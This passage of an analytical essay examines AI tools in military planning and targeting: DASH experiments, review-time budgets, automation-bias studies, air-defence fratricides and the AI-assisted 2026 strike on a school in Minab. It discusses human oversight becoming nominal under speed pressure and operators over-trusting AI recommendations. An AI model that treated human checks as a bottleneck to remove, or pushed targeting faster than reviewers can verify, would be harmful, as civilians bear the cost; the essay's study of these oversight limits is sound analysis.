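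The Air Force tested a longer part of the process in May 2026, in a follow-up called MASH that joined the tools for all three DASH tasks. Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software the team completed five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes each. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was continuing. Still, a five- or sixfold speedup for a whole tasking is probably a better guide to what a crew would gain than a 400-fold one for a single step.

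Even this measurement may stop before anyone makes the decision. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports Ohlund saying that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general. If the crew now delivers six packages an hour and the general needs 15 minutes for each, two packages an hour join a queue. After six hours, twelve are waiting, and the newest will wait three hours. The measurement also doesn't show how well people judge when they hurry, and War on the Rocks (2026) observes that operational pressure increasingly makes human judgment look like a bottleneck to remove.

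Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long and ran one after another, making one of them instant would shorten the work by about 8%. Tools for the other steps are possible, but according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), existing research has largely not explored AI architectures that support the entire planning cycle.

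An older Army test, in 2021, included human checking. Software suggested where to look, and analysts then searched about 700 square kilometres of imagery for targets. The search took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. He put accuracy at 44% for the software alone, about 85% for people alone and more than 95% for both together.

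These percentages are probably the share of reported targets that were real, which is what the article's term, "precision", normally means. They probably aren't the share of all targets found, since analysts who look only where the software directs them can't find the targets it missed. The test therefore doesn't show how many targets both missed. The fivefold gain in speed is credible, but it may have come partly from not looking at most of the imagery.

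Software can also save staff without saving time. According to an assessment cited by CSIS, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System in later exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Using about a hundredth of the staff does not mean that each decision took a hundredth of the time. The comparison is also between exercises and a war.

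### From a decision to a correct effect

After the order, an aircraft still has to reach the target, and the plan has to work. Suppose the flight takes an hour, a flaw in the plan shows only on arrival, and the crew then starts again. With the planning times above, one attempt takes 90 minutes by hand and about 74 with the software. Dividing by the share of plans that work gives the average time to a correct effect:

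| Share of plans that work | By hand | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for both | 100 minutes | 82 minutes |
| 90% by hand, 70% with the software | 100 minutes | 106 minutes |
| 48% by hand, 97% with the software | 188 minutes | 76 minutes |

In the second row, the crew with the faster planner takes longer on average, because its extra failures add more time than the software saves. The last row uses the viability figures from DASH-3, and most of its gain comes from better plans. If the software's plans also worked only 48% of the time, the average would fall only to about 154 minutes. Accuracy therefore affects the final result more than whether a plan takes 8 or 80 seconds.

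The example also leaves out harm that a second attempt can't undo. A plan that directs a weapon at the wrong building can kill people, whereas one that fails because a camera can't see through cloud only wastes a flight.

Larger air operations involve even more fixed time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote this remark in *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study, but also describe a regular planning cycle for air sorties that still needs 72 hours' notice. Removing 16 minutes from that would save less than half a percent. They think software could greatly shorten the cycle by speeding up many steps at once, but the tools they propose do not yet exist.

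### What the experiments leave out

None of the published DASH results measures how well the tools work when an enemy plants false information. Software that takes eight seconds to plan an attack on a missile launcher can plan one on a decoy just as quickly. After the latest DASH, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, Ohlund said the series was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems and game theory. This suggests the earlier scenarios required less of this kind of judgment.

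The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of old data, a problem that speed can partly solve. A vehicle driving at 60 km/h covers 16 kilometres while people spend 16 minutes planning, but only about 130 metres in eight seconds. But if its reported position was already an hour old when planning began, the vehicle may be 60 kilometres away even with instant planning. The tools in DASH-3 worked from a prepared briefing that included each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, a number that an enemy's new jammer can make wrong overnight in a war.

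It is also hard to tell whether the Air Force would get the same results with other crews. The public accounts give percentages but omit the number of plans, the rules for calling a plan viable, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. For DASH-3, they compare people with software but give no viability figure for the two working together, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tools. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the experiments, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026) that such teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. Frost also reported that operators would love to have the tools "tomorrow", which is good evidence that they found the tools useful but weaker evidence about the quality of their decisions.

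More data evidently exist, because in the latest DASH experiment software recorded performance measures for each trial, with and without the companies' tools, and showed them to the participants in real time. Neither the official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), nor the news report, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), includes any times or error rates.

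### Where the savings have been disappointing

Officials who use AI outside these experiments describe mixed results. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, November 2026) reports on a discussion between two of them. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place" and had taken a large burden off analysts. Some of the time saved was in training, because models learn in a fraction of the days or months that analysts had needed to train themselves and each other.

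Damchik was much less satisfied with automated intelligence analysis. He said people had continually overpromised it and that it "doesn't exist today". He thought AI could speed up research and database queries but couldn't replace the analyst's judgment. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, also described AI as an aid to people, not a replacement. He found it most useful for removing low-value work and gave examples from personnel and logistics. Neither official gave measurements, and the view that analysis is partly an art could soon become outdated as models improve. But that view fits the experiments, where software saved the most time on narrow tasks with prepared inputs.

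Gathering data can take longer than analysing it. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that before software like Maven's, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By Amdahl's law, making the analysis instant would have sped up their work by a factor of only 1.03, while making the data gathering instant would have sped it up by a factor of 33. Much of that larger gain could come from software that connects databases and uses no neural network.

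Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco likewise identify access to data, not software development, as the main obstacle to the planning tools they propose. Much of the data these tools would need is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The company behind the best tool in DASH-3 had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand. If such preparation takes one person eight hours and each plan then takes 18 minutes less, the time saved exceeds the preparation time after 27 plans, provided the data stay valid that long.

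## How much control a human supervisor keeps

Faster software can give a supervisor more time for each decision, or more decisions to make in the same time. Commanders can't change how long they have to respond to an incoming missile, but staff who choose buildings to attack usually set their own deadlines.

### The interception time budget

Suppose an object is flying straight at the air base at speed $v$ when the crew first sees it at distance $d$. The crew needs time to build a track, and the interceptor needs time to reach the object. A person can use only what is left:

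$$t_{\text{person}} = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{track}} - t_{\text{flight}}$$

If the crew first sees the object at 30 km, and tracking and the interceptor's flight together take 90 seconds, the budget looks like this:

| Speed of the object | Time until it arrives | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 600 s | 510 s |
| 250 m/s | 120 s | 30 s |
| 333 m/s | 90 s | 0 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 30 s | none |

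The calculation is crude, because an interceptor meets fast and slow objects at different distances, but it shows that the need for machine speed depends on the threat. Against a propeller drone at 50 m/s, the officer has eight and a half minutes, enough to call air traffic control, turn a camera towards the object and ask a colleague. Firing automatically would gain the base almost nothing. At 250 m/s, roughly the speed of an airliner or a subsonic cruise missile, the officer has 30 seconds, perhaps enough for one radio call.

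In the last row, removing the officer doesn't help either, because even an automatic launch comes a minute too late. If the officer needs 30 seconds, waiting for approval changes the outcome only for objects flying at 250 to 333 m/s. Slower objects leave enough time for approval, and faster ones get through even with an automatic launch. If the object emerges from behind a hill 10 km away, the range drops to about 83 to 111 m/s, so a fairly fast drone can fall within it.

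Automating the earlier steps can give the officer more time. If a network confirms the track 20 seconds sooner, the officer has 50 seconds instead of 30. A radar post 15 km further out adds another minute for an object moving at 250 m/s. The crew can use the extra time for checking or reserve it for launching a second interceptor if the first misses.

Many slow objects can use up the time too. If 20 drones arrive together at 50 m/s, one officer has about 25 seconds for each, which is less than for the single cruise missile. The officer could approve the whole group as targets at once, but that would include any friendly aircraft mislabeled as part of the group.

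If an overloaded officer doesn't respond in time, the result depends on the system's mode. A system with a human in the loop needs the officer's approval to fire, so a real missile gets through. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless the officer stops it, and its target may be an airliner with a broken transponder.

### What makes approval a real check

For staff work without an incoming missile, the average time available is

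$$\text{review time per decision} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{hours}}{\text{decisions}}$$

Four officers who together review 960 proposals in an eight-hour shift have two minutes for each. If new software produces seven times as many proposals, they have 17 seconds for each, and the unit would need 28 officers to restore the two minutes. These review times are upper limits, because officers also take breaks and answer the telephone, and proposals tend to arrive in bursts.

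Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for limits on speed and scale that keep military systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". The formula expresses part of this demand in minutes, which an inspector could check, but someone would still have to set the minimum.

Two minutes of review add little oversight if the officer spends them looking at the same radar track that the software has already scored. To check the software's assessment, the officer needs independent information, such as a flight plan or a radio call. The officer also needs to understand the system's specific limits, not just its average accuracy. For example, an officer who knows that the network was trained without snow scenes can discount its labels in a snowstorm.

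Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. If a commander demands a written explanation for every refusal but none for an approval, approving is easier, even for an officer with enough time and good reasons for doubt. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that current tests of AI models provide little evidence of how systems behave in hierarchical, high-pressure settings such as military operations. It also warns that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage users to defer to the models.

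Agents make some of these conditions harder to meet. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and concluded that human oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator". An agent that remembers earlier work can change from week to week without any declared update, so its supervisor's training goes out of date. When agents delegate tasks to other agents, failures more quickly affect the picture that commanders see. The paper doesn't assess how well people can supervise such systems, because that would require experiments with human subjects.

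### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

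Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on the AI varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

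The curve compares different people, not the same people before and after a course. It therefore cannot show whether a short introduction to AI makes operators too trusting, or whether only longer training corrects this. Switching was also not always an error, because about half of the advice was right.

The practice results suggest a simpler reason for switching, which is that participants could hardly do the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have scored 50%. This gave them good reason to follow a system that the instructions described as extensively tested. People who got every practice round wrong switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Skill at the task may therefore reduce switching about as much as knowledge of AI does.

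Soldiers might behave differently from the public, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the answer. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3%) for the others, after adjustment for sex, age, practice score, and background in and attitudes to AI. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

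Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the others in 45.1%. They conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because of how the rounds seem to have entered the count. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of rounds with AI advice is

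$$236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

The analysis contains 516 rounds, so it apparently includes those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis records 229 rejections of correct advice. If about half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, that would be a rejection rate of nearly 90%, so most of the recorded rejections were probably cases of agreement.

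The same counting also understates the harm from wrong advice, because participants whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to give up. Cadets scored 77% in practice and the others 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, bad advice led cadets to give up a right answer roughly 11% of the time and the others roughly 35% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that the cadets' advantage is larger than the published figures indicate.

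Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. In their adjusted analysis, neither background in AI nor the practice score predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets may have tried harder because they expect to do such work. Only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey. The public also took it three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

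Real operators may be easier to mislead than either group. Both experiments made participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using the Maven Smart System sees the software's yellow box along with the picture. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. These errors can happen when analysts review only what Maven has flagged.

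A more accurate system can also make its users less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose one program gets 10% of its labels wrong and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of all labels are wrong after review. A better program gets only 2% wrong, but its more trusting reviewer catches 20% of those errors, so 1.6% of all labels are still wrong. A fivefold reduction in the program's errors therefore reduces the final errors by only a fifth.

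### Air-defence crews that fired at the wrong aircraft

The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, made the opposite mistake to automation bias. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when it detected an aircraft that had just left Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One of them also attributed to it a military transponder code that probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The cruiser fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

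Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner but that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports at least the narrower claim that the recorded data were correct.

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews followed incorrect output from an automated system and shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both men on board, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units usually defaulted to the automated settings, which made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

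According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, which Horowitz and Kahn cite, the Patriot system classified the Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with little on spotting false alarms. The ministry judged that if the crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

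These versions of Aegis and Patriot judged aircraft by fixed rules that engineers had written, not with neural networks, so the accidents do not show how often a learned system would be wrong. They are evidence of how crews behave, which applies to learned systems too. A frightened crew can read ambiguous data as an attack whether the data come from a formula or a network, and an operator can attach a correct transponder code to the wrong track in either case. A unit's habits also influence whether anybody questions a label.

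After the Tornado's loss, investigators could read the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and see why an aircraft had met them, but a neural network has no such criteria to read. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that people propose to extend autonomous targeting from confined air-defence settings to ground operations and cities. The record of air defence may make autonomous targeting look safer than it would be in those settings, because most civilian aircraft fly published routes and carry transponders, while civilians on the ground do neither.

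Friendly aircraft have remained at risk since 2003. In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose crew survived. According to the Navy's published investigation, the causes included poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the practice of crew members challenging a mistaken decision. The lack of backup means that the ship's crew either were not free to refuse or did not use that freedom.

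Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the Iran war (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). According to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, one of the pilots was flying missions again within about a month, when an Iranian missile hit his aircraft.

On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after drone and missile attacks on ships there. The F-16's pilot ejected safely. The military is still investigating, so it is not yet known whether software played any part. Toropin also reports that the Pentagon will now call such cases "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

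### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing followed a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that drew attention to AI-assisted targeting.

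The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a manufacturer, so commission members heard informed opinion mainly from people outside the weapons programmes.

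Still, the Tornado case alone supports the claim that approval may not be enough, because a trained crew approved a wrong engagement. But it would go too far to say that approval achieves nothing. In the West Point experiment, wrong advice changed few of the cadets' answers, although they had time to answer and were not under fire.

Commanders can also exercise control by setting the score at which a system lists someone as a target. Lowering that score from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, can add thousands of people to the list before anyone reviews it. Early reports on Lavender, Israel's target-scoring database, said that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, consider this probably incorrect and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, giving each reviewer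 more time would not have changed the main decision, which was how much confidence to require.

### The case for acting faster

Supporters of automation can point to the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft hit with two missiles in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire in defence, and the ship's automatic Phalanx gun was in standby mode. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the same waters about 14 months later, its crew had a recent example of the danger of waiting to fire.

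The two death tolls allow a rough comparison. Suppose that holding fire against a hostile object always costs 37 lives, and that firing at a harmless one always costs 290. If $p$ is the chance that the object is hostile, firing costs fewer lives on average when

$$37\,p > 290\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{290}{327} \approx 89\%$$

The probability that an object skimming the waves towards a warship at missile speed is hostile may well exceed 89%, which is a good argument for automatic guns that engage only such objects. The probability is far below 89% for an unidentified aircraft near a civilian air route, unless the crew has strong additional evidence.

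People also make mistakes. The Vincennes crew reached the wrong conclusion even though its instruments were correct, and soldiers in the 2024 comparison missed or misidentified about one tank in six. Replacing a stressed person with a more accurate system would save lives if the system stayed more accurate in the same conditions. A fair comparison would also have to test the person and the software both separately and together.

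Task & Purpose reports that Votel, a retired general, favours using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants urgent attention to autonomous targeting but grants that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

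Deptula's distinction is useful, but a formal right of approval doesn't settle which category a system belongs to. An officer with two minutes, a flight plan and a telephone uses AI as support, but the same officer has hardly any control with only four seconds and a single button. The argument for reducing oversight to gain speed is also much stronger when defending a ship under attack than when striking a list of buildings, because most of the buildings will still be there in an hour.

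### Training, uncertainty displays and second looks

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Tesla's driver-assistance software, aviation and air defence, and recommends training, better design and better organisational processes. The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they don't isolate its effect. Experience alone doesn't reliably protect against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

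The content of training probably matters more than its length. A crew that practises only with real attacks learns to assume that every alarm means an attack. For the threat classifier in the earlier example, a realistic exercise in quiet conditions would include about ten false alarms for every real one. It should also include attacks that trigger no alarm, so that the crew practises spotting threats the classifier misses.

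Displays of uncertainty seem to influence at least some users. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser, human or AI, as well tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so although the experiment shows that cadets take such information seriously, it doesn't show that the information improves their decisions. On a real screen, displayed confidence could improve decisions only if it was well calibrated.

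Longer explanations don't necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the best designs make users think critically and check outputs independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation that takes 20 seconds to read also uses up two thirds of the time the officer has to respond to the cruise missile.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, analyse an imaginary air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. If controllers can't understand a recommendation in time, it has no benefit, and they may start to ignore the software or accept its advice without understanding it. Recommendations that keep changing are another problem. In air defence, two tracks with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 might swap places at every radar sweep. Designers can prevent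 this by changing the order only when the difference exceeds a set margin. The analysis is a design exercise and doesn't include a trial with controllers.

Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. This works best when the software is often wrong. If only one alarm in eleven is real, an officer who approves half of them is clearly approving too many. But if 97% of recommendations are valid, a careful officer has about a one in five chance of properly approving 50 in a row:

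$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

An officer who gives 50 approvals in a row has not necessarily stopped checking. A unit would learn more by planting known errors in an exercise. Planting false targets in a live system would be far too dangerous. If an officer catches all 20 errors planted in an exercise, their true catch rate is very probably above 86%, at least for errors of that kind under exercise conditions.

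A second reviewer can catch wrong recommendations that the first one missed. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of them, only 4% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. The combined miss rate will probably be closer to 12% when the second reviewer can see the first one's approval. Unless the unit adds staff, using two reviewers also halves the time each has per decision.

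An easier measure is to have officers record their own judgment before they see the software's, as the participants in both aircraft experiments did. Those experiments didn't test the reverse order, so they don't measure how much this helps. The measure is impractical when the software searches more imagery than people could look at.

The Tornado case suggests that waiting can serve as a second check, because a few more radar readings may correct a wrong classification. A compulsory ten-second wait would take a third of the officer's 30 seconds against a cruise missile at 250 m/s, but about 2% of the time available against the slow drone. A sensible rule would therefore make the wait depend on the object's speed and distance.

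## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel jointly began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the US campaign, staff worked through targets very quickly, even when no incoming missile forced them to. On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to a Reuters figure cited in the Foreign Policy In Focus article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Reuters figure doesn't show how many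 targets Maven proposed, because "supported" could also mean that the software only displayed targets officers had chosen years earlier.

Accounts conflict on the language model's role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, as embedded in Maven and suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference may be partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer nominates it. The New York Times account is more specific and probably safer to rely on. Neither account establishes that Claude handled the Minab record.

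### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure that Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) takes from The Washington Post. With the review-time formula from the previous section, a single reviewer would have had

$$\frac{86{,}400\text{ s}}{1{,}000\text{ targets}} \approx 86\text{ s per target}$$

Twenty reviewers on duty throughout the first day, which would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts, would have had about 29 minutes for each target. By the end of the first month, the total had reached 13,000 targets, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). At the same staffing level, reviewers would have averaged about 66 minutes per target over the month, more than twice the time available on the first day.

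The figure of 20 reviewers is an assumption, and staff can review targets before a war starts. If they had spread the first day's reviews over five days, each target would have had 144 minutes. Even 29 minutes is enough to open a recent satellite image and notice a playground. The pace made a careful check less likely, but it doesn't explain why the school was on the list.

### How the school became a target

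The school's land was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls separated what is now a medical clinic from neighbouring buildings.

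According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to MIDB, the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, which still described an IRGC facility.

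Another check should have caught this. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, intelligence officers should verify old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) against imagery or data from the NGA, which handles Maven's imagery work. The article adds that Iran's navy, to which the site supposedly belonged, had long been a low priority for the DIA.

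According to The Decoder, the imagery used was seven years old. If so, its age can't explain the error, because images from 2019 would already have shown the entrances and the play area. Either nobody examined the images closely, or someone did and left the classification unchanged.

Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Accounts differ on whether anybody saw a warning. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, cites CNN in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) for the claim that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter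 that draws on Bloomberg, reports that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it didn't.

Both could be true if the warning was in one system and never appeared in the other. Whether a commander saw the warning matters for assigning blame, because a commander who sees a warning and overrides it has not been misled by the software.

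Under US doctrine, a military commander decides whether to strike. The doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone began vetting the Minab target before two cruise missiles hit the school. The Pentagon has not said who approved the strike or what that person saw.

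### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives the lowest, 156 civilians including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, of whom 123 were children. Early reports were higher. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave a figure of at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave a figure of about 180. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent.

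The UN mission's count is probably the best available, because neither side in the war ran the investigation. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died in total. Iranian state media gave the same number for children alone, so someone may have confused the two figures.

### What the inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Central Command received the findings in April, according to an official cited by Egypt Independent. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a review of the intelligence was also delayed. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold them until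 after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that they were still unpublished.

Most of what is publicly known about the contents comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September 2026 investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the failures they described: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site.

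EconoTimes, Chennamkulath and Erfan all relay the same investigation, so they add no evidence beyond what Bloomberg's sources said. The Los Angeles Times and New York Times reports separately support the account of stale data. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much has less support. It is also harder to establish, because investigators can read an old database entry but have to ask people how much they trusted a program.

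The reported findings do not establish that a slower review would have spared the school or that the strike would not have happened without Maven, though both are common and plausible inferences. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, overstates the case, since the text beneath it lists reliance on AI as one of three failures.

### Software, stale data or missing staff

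The wrong label was in the database before Maven used it, and officers working from that database by hand would have read the same label. Such errors also predate Maven. The Decoder notes that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism.

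Palantir likewise told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." This is a fair point about who maintains the database, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole arrangement, because an old label matters more when a program ranks sites for attack.

In Minab, the error was in the description of a correctly located building. Nobody needed a neural network to find the building, so Maven's detection accuracy, which Air Force Times cites in an article that also mentions Minab, has little to do with this case.

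The number of targets offers a stronger argument that software contributed. Suppose one record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A list of 100 targets then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such building:

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 10\%$$

For a list of 1,000, the chance is about 63%, and 13,000 targets would contain 13 such buildings on average. Software that lengthens the list therefore leads to more wrong strikes unless checking keeps up, even if the records are no less accurate. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

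Other critics point to cuts in the staff and programmes meant to protect civilians. In 2022, the Pentagon launched a programme that called for maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

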